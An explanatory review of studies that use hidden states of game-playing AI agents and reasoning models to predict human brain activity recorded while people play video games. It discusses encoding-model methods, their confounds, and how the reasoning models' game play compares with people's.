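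In the game Bait, for example, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door without falling into a hole. Pushing a box into a hole removes both. Some later levels have no key, so the player has to make one by pushing metal into a mould. But a first-time player sees only coloured squares, and has to find out which one is deadly and which one opens the door.

Later levels introduced new objects and rules, so players still had something to learn near the end of a game. But as Botos and colleagues point out, the new rules never contradicted earlier ones. The recordings therefore can't show how the brain responds when a familiar rule stops working, which is what the change-detection task in AutumnBench tests. Players also finished about a quarter of the levels without winning, so the recordings include much confusion as well as competent play.

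*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (2026) describes video games as a promising way to study the brain because they are continuous and involve many mental processes at once. But none of the games in this dataset isolates a single ability, so even an excellent prediction of brain activity doesn't show whether it depends on perception, memory, planning or something else.

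### From hidden states to predictions

The network is given a recorded game instead of playing one. Botos and colleagues gave reasoning models a text description of each state, listing the colours and positions of the objects, the score and the player's inventory. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of this input, before the model had written anything. Oota and colleagues gave VLMs and action models four frames from each scan, spaced half a second apart. Depending on the condition, the prompt asked for the next move, asked for a step-by-step analysis, or was empty. They let the model write its reply and recorded the hidden state at the end of the reply, so their features depend on the reply as well as the game.

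Each layer of the network then provides a vector of features, *x*ₜ, for each scan *t*. Because the BOLD signal lags behind the activity that causes it, the regression predicts a voxel's signal from the features of several earlier scans:

ŷₜ = *w*₁·*x*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂·*x*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃·*x*ₜ₋₃ + *w*₄·*x*ₜ₋₄

With two-second scans, the delays are 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Each delay has its own weights, so the regression can fit a fast response in one voxel and a slower one in another.

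Fitting these weights is difficult because there are so many of them. A hidden state of 3,584 numbers at four delays requires 14,336 weights per voxel, while five runs provide only 1,365 scans after Oota and colleagues trim the ends. Ordinary regression could match those scans perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new ones. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

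Σₜ (*y*ₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ(‖*w*₁‖² + ‖*w*₂‖² + ‖*w*₃‖² + ‖*w*₄‖²)

where *y*ₜ is the recorded signal and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature, the best weight is Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + λ). If Σ*x*² is 1,000, a λ of 1,000 therefore halves the weight that ordinary regression would choose. Researchers pick λ by trying several values on part of the training data.

The fitted regression is called an encoding model. Researchers use it to predict scans that were not used to fit it, then compute the correlation *r* between the predicted and recorded signals. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Published figures are usually averages over many voxels and people.

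The two studies of foundation models made different choices at several steps:

| | Botos and colleagues | Oota and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the brain analysis | 21 | 32 |
| Input to the network | Text | Images, with or without a text prompt |
| Hidden state recorded | Before the reply | At the end of the reply |
| Delays | 4–10 seconds | 2–8 seconds |
| Held-out data | Three of each game's nine levels | One of six runs |
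| Regressors for key presses, game, level and time | Yes | No |
| Untrained network as a control | Yes | No |

Because of these differences, an *r* of 0.05 in one study is not equivalent to an *r* of 0.05 in the other.

### What else could produce the score

Neighbouring scans look alike because the BOLD signal changes slowly. If researchers held out scans at random, the regression could do well on a test scan just because the scans on either side of it were in the training data. Both studies avoid this by holding out whole blocks of play. Botos and colleagues also subtract part of the previous scan from each scan, *y*′ₜ = *y*ₜ − ρ*y*ₜ₋₁, where ρ is the typical correlation between one scan and the next. When Oota and colleagues applied the same correction as a check, their VLM's lead over EMPA, an agent that infers a game's rules and plans with them, was below 0.01 at every layer they tested,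 compared with 0.034 in their main analysis.

Both studies test the regression on new levels of games that also appear in the training data. If the game Chase produces more activity in a brain region than the game Bait does, a feature that only identifies the game would predict part of that region's activity. Holding out a whole run doesn't prevent this, because the other runs contain the same games.

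Key presses cause a similar problem. Pressing keys activates the motor cortex, and what is on the screen affects which keys people press. Hidden states that represent only the screen could therefore predict motor cortex activity without containing anything like a plan.

To deal with these problems, Botos and colleagues add nuisance regressors, which are extra features that separately account for the keys the player pressed, the game and level, and the time within the episode and the experiment. They use a version of ridge regression with a separate λ for each group of features, and score only the part of the prediction that comes from the network. This removes much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. If the hidden states and the key-press regressors contain the same information, the regression can divide the weight between them, and the network's score then includes some of what the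 key presses would have predicted anyway.

Oota and colleagues did not include key-press regressors and acknowledge that they can't exclude a contribution from movement. They therefore treat their results in frontal and motor regions as alignment, not as direct evidence of motor planning.

#### Features, layers and voxels

A larger set of features gives the regression more ways to find a match, so a network with thousands of activations might beat a small agent for that reason alone. Botos and colleagues gave nearly all their models the same number of features by using principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated features with fewer combinations of them. Oota and colleagues compared their networks with EMPA after reducing the hidden states to eight features, the number they used for EMPA.

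Researchers often fit a regression for every layer and report the best result, which can also inflate the score. Suppose a network has 29 sets of hidden states whose true scores are all 0.03, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest score would average about 0.04. In practice the bias should be smaller, because neighbouring layers are similar and their errors are correlated. Oota and colleagues choose the best layer using the held-out scores themselves, and say this makes their peak values slightly too high. They also publish the scores of other layers, and Botos and colleagues show the median and worst layers beside the best.

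Averaging only over voxels with good scores has a much larger effect. The average for the VLM that Oota and colleagues prompted was 0.047 over all voxels, but 0.148 over voxels with *r* above 0.05. The second average has to be above 0.05, and even features unrelated to the brain would exceed 0.05 in some voxels by chance. The average over all voxels, which they treat as their main measure, is therefore a better guide.

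#### Untrained and shuffled networks

As with probes, a copy of the network with random weights serves as a control. Even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors for similar game states, which can raise a regression's score. In the models Botos and colleagues tested this way, the trained networks scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as the untrained ones.

The untrained control shows that training matters, but not which part of it. A trained network may do better because it represents the rules of the game or because it has learned more useful ways to represent colours and positions in text.

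To test whether the timing of the hidden states matters, Botos and colleagues shuffled them within an episode, a level or a whole game, then fitted the regression again. After a shuffle within a level, the hidden states still belong to the right level but no longer match what was happening at each moment. The score fell substantially after this shuffle, so some of the alignment depends on events within levels, not only on which level someone was playing.

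The same test would help clarify Oota and colleagues' results. They describe recording a separate hidden state for every scan, but in their appendix on predicting players' actions, they call the representations constant within each level. If that also applied to the brain analysis, the scores could reflect only differences between levels.

### How large is an *r* of 0.05?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the prediction explains when optimally scaled. An *r* of 0.05 corresponds to 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the variance in a voxel's signal.

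Such a small correlation can still be reliable. Six trimmed runs contain 1,638 scans. If these were independent, the random error in one voxel's correlation would be about 0.025, and averaging over many voxels and people would reduce it further. Neighbouring scans are not independent, so Oota and colleagues shuffled blocks of ten scans 5,000 times to estimate the correlations that chance would produce. A significant result shows only that the alignment is unlikely to be zero, and the alignment may still be very weak.

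Most of the remaining 99.75% may be impossible for any model to predict. It includes scanner noise, the effects of breathing and head movements, and thoughts unrelated to the game. Researchers normally estimate how much is unpredictable with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how unreliable the recordings are. They might show people the same film twice and measure how well the two recordings of a voxel correlate. If the correlation is *c*, a perfect model of the part that repeats would correlate with either recording at √*c*.

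For example, if *c* is 0.04, the ceiling is 0.2, so an *r* of 0.05 is a quarter of the best possible correlation and accounts for 6.25% of the explainable variance. If *c* is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7, and the same *r* accounts for only 0.5% of the explainable variance.

This method doesn't work for the game recordings because no two people see the same game. Botos and colleagues compared the players' sequences of key presses on their first attempt at each level. In the first level of Bait, 14 of 21 players had produced a unique sequence by the fifth step. In almost every game and level, nearly all the sequences had diverged within 10 to 15 steps. Comparing two attempts by the same person doesn't work either, because the player knows more the second time.

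Even when the ceiling is unknown, researchers can compare two networks in the same voxels of the same people, because the ceiling is the same for both. Comparisons between regions are much less informative. A network may score higher in visual cortex than in frontal cortex because it resembles visual processing more closely, or because the recordings there are cleaner. Botos and colleagues attribute the differences between regions largely to signal quality.

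They also compare their scores with those from an earlier experiment that used a language model to predict people's brain activity as they listened to stories. In one region, the middle frontal gyrus, both studies found an *r* of about 0.04. The scores are therefore normal for the field, but this comparison doesn't measure how close they are to the ceiling in the games.

A new experiment could fix this. Botos and colleagues suggest having players repeat levels they have mastered, where they have little left to learn, or watch recordings of their own games. They also suggest levels with long corridors, where all players would make nearly the same moves until they reached a junction.

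### Dividing up the explained variance

Two sets of features can predict the brain equally well for the same reason or for different ones. Variance partitioning distinguishes these cases by fitting three encoding models, one with feature set A, one with B and one with both. If *R*² is the share of variance that each model explains in held-out data, then:

- unique to A = *R*²(A and B) − *R*²(B)
- unique to B = *R*²(A and B) − *R*²(A)
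- shared = *R*²(A) + *R*²(B) − *R*²(A and B)

Suppose A alone explains 0.08 of the variance, B alone explains 0.07, and together they explain 0.10. Then 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 is unique to A, 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 is unique to B, and 0.08 + 0.07 − 0.10 = 0.05 is shared. A and B have similar scores, but half of the variance they explain together can be explained by either one.

Now suppose the two sets together explain only 0.075. The part unique to B is then 0.075 − 0.08 = −0.005. A share of variance can't be negative, so this suggests that adding B made the predictions worse. Ordinary regression avoids this on the training data because it can set B's weights to zero. On held-out data, predictions can get worse because the weights were estimated from noisy scans. If B adds little new information, errors in the weights can hurt the predictions more than the information helps. Using a single penalty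 for both sets may also hurt the predictions if neither set is well served by it, and a small negative value may just be chance.

A negative part also distorts the others. In this example the shared part is 0.08 + 0.07 − 0.075 = 0.075, which is more than the 0.07 that B explains by itself.

Oota and colleagues use this method to compare a network's hidden states under their action and reasoning prompts. For one action model, the part unique to the reasoning prompt was −0.004, and they describe the reasoning features as redundant. This is reasonable if it means that those features added nothing the regression could use once it had the action features. The reasoning features did contain information about the brain, since they predicted its activity well on their own.

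The units are also somewhat uncertain. The parts are labelled *R*², but for the VLM they add up to about 0.045, which is close to its average correlation of 0.047 and far above the square of that correlation, about 0.002. The average of the squared correlations over many voxels can exceed the square of the average correlation, but probably not by a factor of 20. The calculation may therefore have used correlations, in which case the percentages are not shares of variance. The sign of each unique part would still show whether adding the second set of features improved or worsened the predictions.

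## Brain recordings compared with agents trained on games

Before researchers compared foundation models with the brain activity of people playing games, they used agents trained on those games. These agents are easier to interpret because their designers know whether they contain a transition function. If people rely on a world model while they play, an agent that has one should predict their brain activity better than an otherwise similar agent without one. In practice, the agents compared have usually differed in other ways too, and features that represent only the screen can predict much of the brain activity that a network trained on the game predicts.

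### Model-free agents and Atari players

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, Space Invaders and the racing game Enduro. They compared the recordings with a deep Q-network (DQN), a model-free agent that estimates the value of each action from the last few frames. The DQN had learned the games without human data. They ran the players' frames through it and fitted an encoding model to predict the brain recordings from the activations of its four hidden layers.

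These activations predicted whether a player was moving left or right with an accuracy of 67.9% in Space Invaders, 75.0% in Pong and 84.3% in Enduro, compared with 50% for guessing. They also predicted brain activity in motor and premotor areas and along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from visual cortex to parietal cortex and helps turn what a person sees into movement.

The players' key presses and the images on the screen might have explained these results, so Cross and colleagues tested four other sets of features: the key presses, a compressed version of the pixels, a DQN trained on a different game, and an autoencoder like the one that compressed frames for Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images and is trained without rewards or actions. In five of the six players, the original DQN predicted brain activity better than all four alternatives.

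The DQN had one advantage in this comparison, because its features came from all its hidden layers and the autoencoder's came from only one. None of the four alternatives was an untrained network.

Cross and colleagues then looked for what the DQN and the brain had in common. For Pong, they labelled every frame with the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. They measured how much these labels differed between each pair of moments, and checked whether the DQN's activations differed in the same pattern. The correlation was 0.53 and 0.55 for the DQN's last two hidden layers, but 0.058 for the raw pixels. Activity in the players' visual, parietal and motor regions also followed the pattern of the labels.

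In Enduro, the weather and time of day change the colours on the screen but not how the player should drive. Some of the DQN's filters, each a group of units that detects one feature anywhere in the image, were insensitive to these changes. Those filters were relatively better at predicting activity in parietal cortex than in early visual cortex. Parietal cortex therefore seems to represent the road and cars without irrelevant detail.

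These are good reasons to think the DQN and the brain encode some of the same facts about the game. They are not evidence of a world model in either, since a DQN never predicts the next state. A simulator would need the ball's velocity, but so would a reflex that moves the paddle to where balls of that speed and direction usually arrive.

#### Better players and better predictions

*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) examines whether agents that play better are also better models of the brain. Haberland and colleagues scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, and compared three DQNs from different stages of the method's development: a baseline DQN, Ape-X and SEED. Ape-X is similar to the baseline but learned from much more play, and it estimates the value of a situation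 separately from the advantage of each action. SEED also has a recurrent memory, which carries information forward from earlier frames.

| Player | Frames of training | Breakout | Space Invaders | Enduro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline DQN | 60 million | 43 | 761 | 373 |
| Ape-X | 800 million | 470 | 2,571 | 500 |
| SEED | 40 billion | 768 | 3,627 | 500 |
| People in the study | – | 70 | 1,347 | 313 |

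Ape-X scored eleven times as high as the baseline in Breakout but predicted brain activity hardly any better. SEED predicted brain activity better than both in every region that Haberland and colleagues examined, with the largest gains in parietal and premotor cortex. When they tested the layers separately, most of SEED's advantage came from the layer after its memory.

Skill alone therefore did not improve the predictions. SEED's memory may have improved them, since people also remember what came before. But SEED was also trained on 50 times as many frames as Ape-X, used a different learning method and received the latest reward as an input. A memory also makes a network's features change more slowly, and slow features may predict the slow BOLD signal well whatever they represent. Testing an untrained copy of SEED would help separate these explanations. Even if the memory is responsible,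 it may only summarise the past, as the car-racing agent's memory may have done.

### Comparing a theory of the game with the brain

A DQN does not represent a game's rules explicitly, so it is poorly suited to testing whether the brain does. Tomov and colleagues used the Explore-Model-Plan Agent (EMPA), which does represent the rules explicitly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) introduced EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* because other game-playing agents needed vast amounts of experience.

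EMPA starts with a vocabulary of possible rules, taken from the Video Game Description Language in which the games are written. A theory is one combination of such rules. As the game goes on, EMPA updates the probability of each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | events) ∝ P(events | theory) × P(theory)

Suppose a green square might either chase the player or move at random, and EMPA starts by assigning the two equal probability. The player is above the square and to its right, so two of the four possible moves bring it closer. A chaser would always make one of those moves, while a random mover would do so half the time. If the square comes closer three times in a row, the probability that it is a chaser rises to 1 / (1 + ½ × ½ × ½), or 89%. If it then steps away, it cannot be a chaser. There are far too many combinations of rules to check them all, so EMPA approximates this calculation.

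EMPA chooses its moves by running candidate sequences of actions through a simulator that follows the rules it has inferred, so it has an internal world model by design. Botos and colleagues point out that its vocabulary and simulator are those of the actual games. This gives it a large advantage over a neural network, which has to work out what kinds of rules there could be.

#### Theories and updates in the scanner

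Tomov and colleagues ran EMPA on each person's recorded play, so that its theory at any moment was based on the same events the person had seen. To use the theory in an encoding model, they converted its rules into numbers by giving each symbol a random vector, combining the vectors of the symbols in each rule, and adding up the results. Theories with many rules in common then have similar vectors. If two theories each have ten equally weighted rules and share nine, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is about 0.9.

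A player's theory can change while the picture stays the same, so this approach can capture differences that features describing only the screen can't. For example, two players may be looking at identical screens, but EMPA would assign them different theories if one had already died by touching a blue square and the other had yet to touch one.

Tomov and colleagues found evidence of theory representations in prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal cortex was also active when EMPA's theory changed, as were occipital cortex, which processes vision, and the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise objects. The theory representations briefly became stronger during these updates. An analysis of how activity in some regions influences activity in others suggested that information flowed from the prefrontal regions to the visual ones. Tomov and colleagues propose that prefrontal cortex uses its theory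 to predict what visual areas should register, and that mismatches there trigger corrections to the theory.

If this is right, the brain has something close to a transition function and revises it when its predictions fail. The evidence for the updates is hard to interpret, though, because EMPA mostly changes its theory when something new happens on the screen, such as an object vanishing, and visual cortex would respond to that whether or not the player learned anything. The direction of information flow between regions is also an inference from a statistical model, because the BOLD signal is too slow to show directly which region acted first.

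#### Errors in the model-free rival

Tomov and colleagues compared EMPA with a Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN), a version of the DQN that uses two copies of its network. After each action, the agent nudges its estimate of that action's value towards

*r* + γ *Q*₂(*s′*, *a*\*), where *a*\* is the action with the highest *Q*₁(*s′*, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy network, *Q*₁, picks the best next action, and the target network, *Q*₂, which lags behind *Q*₁, estimates that action's value. If one network did both, it would tend to pick actions whose value it had overestimated.

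Tomov and colleagues found that EMPA matched brain activity better than the DDQN did. When Botos and colleagues went through the original code, however, they found seven errors in the DDQN:

- When exploring at random, the agent chose between only two of its six actions.
- It received the difference between successive frames, which discards information about where things are.
- The code limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so large and small rewards could look the same.
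- Loading a saved agent restored the target network twice and the policy network not at all, which left the policy network with random weights.
- A wrong condition meant that the program could save a worse version over a better one.
- The target network updated at irregular intervals.
- The program never set its random seed, so nobody could reproduce a training run exactly.

The loading error could have been especially damaging to the brain comparison. If the researchers took their features from a reloaded policy network, they were comparing EMPA with an untrained network. The original study had no untrained control that might have revealed this.

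Botos and colleagues corrected the errors and tested 256 training configurations for each game. They also gave the DDQN a separate input channel for each type of object, so that it no longer had to learn to tell colours apart. They then repeated the comparison on 21 of the players. EMPA's theory vectors still predicted brain activity better than the DDQN in 19 of 23 regions. If the regions were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 770 tries. But neighbouring regions are often active together and all the data come from the same people, so the result is less certain than that.

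EMPA's advantage is consistent but very small in absolute terms. In their analysis, neither agent's average correlation reached 0.01 in any region, so each accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance. Apart from small clusters in visual cortex, most voxels showed no significant prediction.

The theory vectors were always likely to score low because they contain the rules but leave out the objects' locations and EMPA's plans. Once EMPA has settled on a theory, its vector hardly changes, while the player's brain activity changes from second to second. The comparison tests whether knowledge of the rules helps predict brain activity, but it doesn't show how well a complete world model would predict it.

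Botos and colleagues also tested EfficientZero V2, which learns a transition function from experience and plans with it. Its representation network, which encodes the current screen, had the best score among these agents in visual cortex, at below 0.015. One would expect such a network to do best in visual cortex, so this is weak evidence against a role for prediction. But it doesn't suggest that learning a transition function made the agent's features much more like the brain's.

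### Super Mario and the untrained network

The Atari studies compared networks that differed in several ways at once. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (2026) tried to vary only what the network learned to do. Five people each played Super Mario Bros. in a scanner for about 15 hours, compared with less than an hour for each of Tomov's players. The researchers then trained small networks of the same basic design, with about 620,000 shared parameters, on frames from the game.

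The researchers trained one network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving right and raising its score. They trained a set of imitation networks, one per player, to predict that player's button presses. They trained a vision network to reproduce the features that ResNet, a large network trained on photographs, extracts from each frame. They also tested ResNet and a copy of the small network with random weights.

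The reinforcement learner predicted brain activity best, followed by the imitation networks, the vision network and the untrained network. The order was nearly the same across people and layers, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But the training objectives differed by less than one percentage point of variance explained. According to one of the paper's reviewers, the untrained network explained around 6 or 7% of the variance. The vision network, ResNet, has 60 million parameters and was trained on more than a million photographs, but it was not significantly better than the untrained network.

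Those percentages aren't comparable with the much lower scores on Tomov's recordings. The Super Mario researchers had many more hours of recordings from each person, and they predicted the average signal in each of about 1,100 brain regions instead of the signal in single voxels. Averaging removes much of the noise.

The untrained network's score fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the input, so it did depend on the picture. They suggest that such a network does especially well on video games because the same few images appear over and over. A jump, for example, always involves much the same arrangement of pixels, and a regression can learn to associate that arrangement with the brain activity that accompanies jumping.

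The networks also predicted activity in the same parts of the brain. Within one person, maps showing where each network predicted activity well had an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of networks. The researchers had expected networks trained to act to do better in motor areas and those trained on images to do better in visual areas, but found no such pattern. The maps differed much more between people, with an average correlation of 0.62. High scores in motor cortex are therefore not evidence that a network represents actions, because a random network produced nearly the same map in this study.

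#### Does skill matter?

Both the reinforcement learner and the imitation networks got better at predicting brain activity as they got better at the game during training. This suggests that learning the game improves these predictions, though not by much.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared levels. A fully trained network did not generally predict the brain better on the levels it played better. Yet the reinforcement learner and the imitation networks predicted the brain well on the same levels, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the player. Prediction apparently depended more on features of the levels, such as how varied they look or how people play them, than on how well the network played them.

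*Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain dynamics during videogame play* gives clearer evidence that what a network learns can affect how well it predicts brain activity. Networks trained on a person's own play predicted that person's actions with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 30–40% for networks trained on someone else's. The personal networks also better predicted activity in motor, somatosensory and visual cortex. But they showed no widespread improvement in the frontoparietal regions involved in planning, where the researchers had expected one. The improvement in motor areas may only reflect better prediction of the person's button presses.

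#### Two new levels

The Super Mario researchers kept two of the 22 levels out of training. Every network predicted brain activity much less accurately on these two levels, and the vision network often did worse than simply predicting the average signal. The reinforcement learner did best, but the untrained network came second, ahead of the imitation networks.

The researchers concluded that the networks were too limited to support claims about brain-like processing, and that large pretrained models would probably be needed. They also acknowledged that the regression itself had failed to generalise, because performance also collapsed for the untrained network and ResNet, neither of which had learned from any of the levels.

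The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews, and the researchers have not yet revised it in response. The first reviewer also suspected that the regression was at fault, and suggested that the paper put less weight on brittleness and more on the small benefits of training. The third disagreed, arguing that the researchers had not fitted the regression to either the ordinary test data or the new levels, so it should do equally well on both. This reviewer suspected that the new levels were unusual or that the analysis contained a mistake.

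The third reviewer overlooks that the ordinary test data, though new, came from the same 20 levels as the data used to fit the regression. If people usually jump in a stretch of one level that has green pipes, the regression can link green pipes to the brain activity of jumping. That link will hold when they play the level again but may fail on a level with different scenery. So the regression could be the cause. But the reviewer may still be right that the new levels were unusual, because there were only two, the researchers chose them arbitrarily, and they gave quite different results.

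The third reviewer thought the reinforcement learner might not have finished learning, which could explain why the untrained network came so close, and noted that the paper didn't compare the learner's play with people's. People also kept learning during the recordings, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. The second reviewer pointed out that ResNet is itself pretrained, so its poor result hardly supports the conclusion that pretraining is the solution. That objection is fair, although ResNet was trained to classify photographs and had no training in acting or following a game over time.

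#### Predicting the brain from a game's memory

The players used an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, to play Super Mario. The same group also predicted the players' brain activity from the contents of the emulator's memory, an even simpler predictor. The Super Mario paper describes these predictions as very brittle.

The memory holds the exact state of the game, including the positions of Mario and the enemies. It doesn't perceive the game, predict what will happen or choose moves. Brain activity depends on what is happening in the game, so any record of what is happening can be used to predict some of that activity. A network's alignment with the brain may arise for the same reason, in which case the alignment is evidence that the network encodes the game's state but not that it can predict or plan.

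### Predicting a ball that is out of sight

In all these games, the frames given to the networks usually showed the objects that mattered. Brain recordings made while an important object is hidden would test prediction better. *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, 2023) uses such recordings from two macaques playing a game called Mental-Pong. The monkey sees a ball move for just over a second. The ball then passes behind a screen for about 0.9 seconds, and the monkey has to move a paddle to intercept it. Electrodes recorded 1,889 neurons or small groups of neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, so the data have none of the delay and blur of fMRI.

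The researchers built most of their models from two parts. An encoder, already trained on images or videos, turned each frame into a vector. A dynamics module then learned to predict the next vector from those before it, using videos of simulated objects that fell, rolled and collided. In the test, the model received the frames in which the ball was visible. While the ball was hidden, it used each predicted vector to predict the next, without further frames. As a control, the researchers repeated the last vector from the visible part. They trained none of the models on Mental-Pong.

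They also tested networks that learned to predict future video frames pixel by pixel, and others that represented a scene as a fixed number of objects. They then measured how well the true state of the hidden ball predicted the neurons' activity. Scores are correlations expressed as percentages.

| What predicted the neurons | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Video encoders VC-1 and R3M, with dynamics | 46–49% |
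| The same encoders, repeating the last visible frame | 19–25% |
| Video encoder VIP, with and without dynamics | 7–18% |
| Image encoders with dynamics | At most 30% |
| Networks trained to predict pixels | 14–25% |
| Networks that divide the scene into objects | 14–23% |
| True position of the hidden ball | 51% |
| True position and velocity | 61% |

The control alone proves little, because a constant vector can't match changing neural activity. The failure of the other models that predict over time is more informative. One of them, a pixel predictor called FitVid, predicted that the ball would stand still. In general, the better one could read the hidden ball's position and velocity from a model, the better the model predicted the neurons (*r* ≈ 0.70). The best models predicted the neurons almost as well as the ball's true position did. This is good evidence that the match depends on tracking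 something that isn't on the screen.

The results also depended on which encoder supplied the vectors. VIP and R3M have the same architecture and learned from the same collection of first-person videos, but with different objectives, and only R3M gave good results. Training a network to predict, even in a compressed form, therefore does not guarantee that it will resemble the brain.

The models ranked quite differently on the neural results than on behaviour. The pixel predictors came closest to human accuracy on a task of judging whether two objects would touch. Across all the models, accuracy on that task had no clear relationship with how well the model tracked the hidden ball.

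An earlier experiment by Rajalingham and others, which Nayebi and colleagues build on, provides even more direct evidence. It compared recurrent networks that tracked the hidden ball throughout with networks that predicted only where it would end up. The networks that tracked the ball matched the monkeys' neurons better, so the monkeys seem to have simulated the ball's path even though they needed only its endpoint to place the paddle.

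However, the monkeys' task required simpler predictions than most games do. Moving the paddle didn't change the ball's path behind the screen, so the experiment tests prediction of the environment but not of the effects of actions. The models also didn't choose moves or consider possible moves when making predictions. In Bait, by contrast, a player has to predict what will happen if it pushes a box into a hole and compare that with what will happen if it doesn't.

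## Reasoning models and humans learning the same new games

Agents like the DDQN learn a game through long practice, but the people Tomov and colleagues scanned had only nine minutes per game. Reasoning models can also attempt a new game without practice, by working out its rules as they play. In *Reason to Play*, Botos and colleagues gave the same games to eight reasoning models: five Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with 9 to 397 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They compared the models' play with people's, then used the models' hidden states to predict the scanned players' brain activity.

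### Finding out what the squares do

The models received each state as text listing the objects by colour and position. The shortest prompt gave only the available actions and the reply format, and longer ones added guidance. At each step a model could reread its reasoning from earlier steps. It had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one.

A run by DeepSeek V3.2 on the game Zelda, with the shortest prompt, shows how much a player has to discover. To win, the player must carry a key to a door. The model's list gave only the coordinates of DARKBLUE, GREEN and ORANGE, and the model had to work out which one it controlled. It wrote about 12,000 characters on this problem before making its first move, which was up. DARKBLUE moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), so the model concluded that it was DARKBLUE. GREEN was 8 squares away and ORANGE was 15, so it planned to visit GREEN first.

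The model won after about 33 moves, when it stepped onto green with orange in its inventory. It inferred that the goal was probably to take orange to green, and on its next attempt it planned to go to orange first. Later in the run it touched a gold object and died. It noted that something called gold might be treasure, then proposed that the object was an enemy. The word "gold" had slightly misled it, and a person who saw only a yellowish square would be less likely to be misled in this way.

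The length of the reasoning also varied with events in the game. In one run on Bait, V3.2 wrote at length at the start of each attempt and whenever something new happened, and very little in between. It also wrote less on later levels. A player building a theory of the game would probably show this pattern, but so might a model that could copy more and more of its earlier text.

### Levels won and steps taken

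In an appendix table, Botos and colleagues report that the eight models won 50% to 87% of levels, but in an experiment on the role of reasoning, they report 11% to 65%. The table appears to leave out levels that a model never reached. For example, a model that wins the first level of a nine-level game and gets stuck on the second has won 50% of the levels it reached, but only 11% of all the levels in the game.

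The lower figures, which seem to count all nine levels, are fairer to compare with people's results. In the scanner experiment, people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, so they played every level. They won 76% of them, compared with 65% for the best model, DeepSeek V3.2. But the conditions still favored people in one way and models in another. A model that got stuck could not try the later levels, some of which were easier. People had to act within 60 seconds while enemies moved, whereas the game paused until a model finished writing.

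Botos and colleagues compared how quickly players discovered a solution by counting the steps up to the first win on each level. They then calculated the distance between the human step counts and each model's step counts on a logarithmic scale. The measure pairs the counts in order of size and averages the gaps between their logarithms. For example, if people took 40, 80 and 160 steps on three levels and a model took 80, 160 and 320, each of the model's counts is twice the human one, so the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69. Identical sets of counts have a distance of 0.

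The closest reasoning model had a distance of 0.28, compared with 3.07 for the DDQN. If the logarithms are natural, which fits the reported step counts, the reasoning model's times typically differed from people's by a factor of about 1.3 and the DDQN's by a factor of about 22.

This difference is large, but the measure has two important limitations. It compares whole sets of times, so a model could score 0 even if it was quickest on the levels that people found hardest. It also includes only levels that the player won. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the eight models in the appendix table, averaged 61 steps across games, not far from people's 73, because the levels it never solved did not count.

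Progress through the levels is a useful check because it does count failures. Within 1,600 steps, the reasoning models reached an average of four to six levels, at a rate similar to people's. The DDQN and EfficientZero, which plans with a learned transition function, rarely got past the first or second level in that time.

The table below gives the median number of steps to a first win in the five games that all 32 people played, again leaving out levels that a player never won. For these results, the reasoning models had extra guidance in their prompt.

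| Player | Bait | Chase | Helper | Lemmings | Zelda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 75 | 124 | 71 | 46 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44 | 68 | 63 | 90 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 48 | 40 | 52 | 70 | 54 |
| EfficientZero | 108 | 145 | 66 | 31 | 386 |
| DDQN | 1,474 | 1,580 | 261 | 215 | 23,940 |
| EMPA | 127 | 455 | 360 | 298 | 197 |

The two DeepSeek models needed fewer steps than people in every game except Lemmings, where the player digs tunnels to guide wandering creatures to safety. Their biggest advantage was in Chase, where the player hunts fleeing birds. Time pressure may have contributed, since people failed to win 46% of Chase levels within the one-minute limit.

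EfficientZero's medians look almost human in some games, but it first practised on three easier levels per game, which neither the people nor the reasoning models did. Its speed also varied widely, with a quarter of its first wins in Zelda taking more than 24,000 steps.

EMPA's results are the most surprising. It has an explicit world model built from the games' own vocabulary of rules, yet it won only 6% of the levels in Bait and 13% in Zelda (appendix table), so good components for a world model evidently don't guarantee good play.

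The reasoning models had their own advantage. They had read an unknown amount of text about games, which Botos and colleagues acknowledge they could not control, and keys, doors and pushable boxes are common in games. Replacing the objects' names with colours hides which object is the key, but a model can still guess that some object probably works like one. People bring similar knowledge to a new game, so the models' prior knowledge makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it also means that the models didn't have to discover every kind of rule from scratch.

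### What the written reasoning contributes

A model's written theory might only describe moves it would have made anyway. Botos and colleagues tested this by removing the earlier reasoning from the model's input while keeping the record of past states and actions. DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 55% to 19%.

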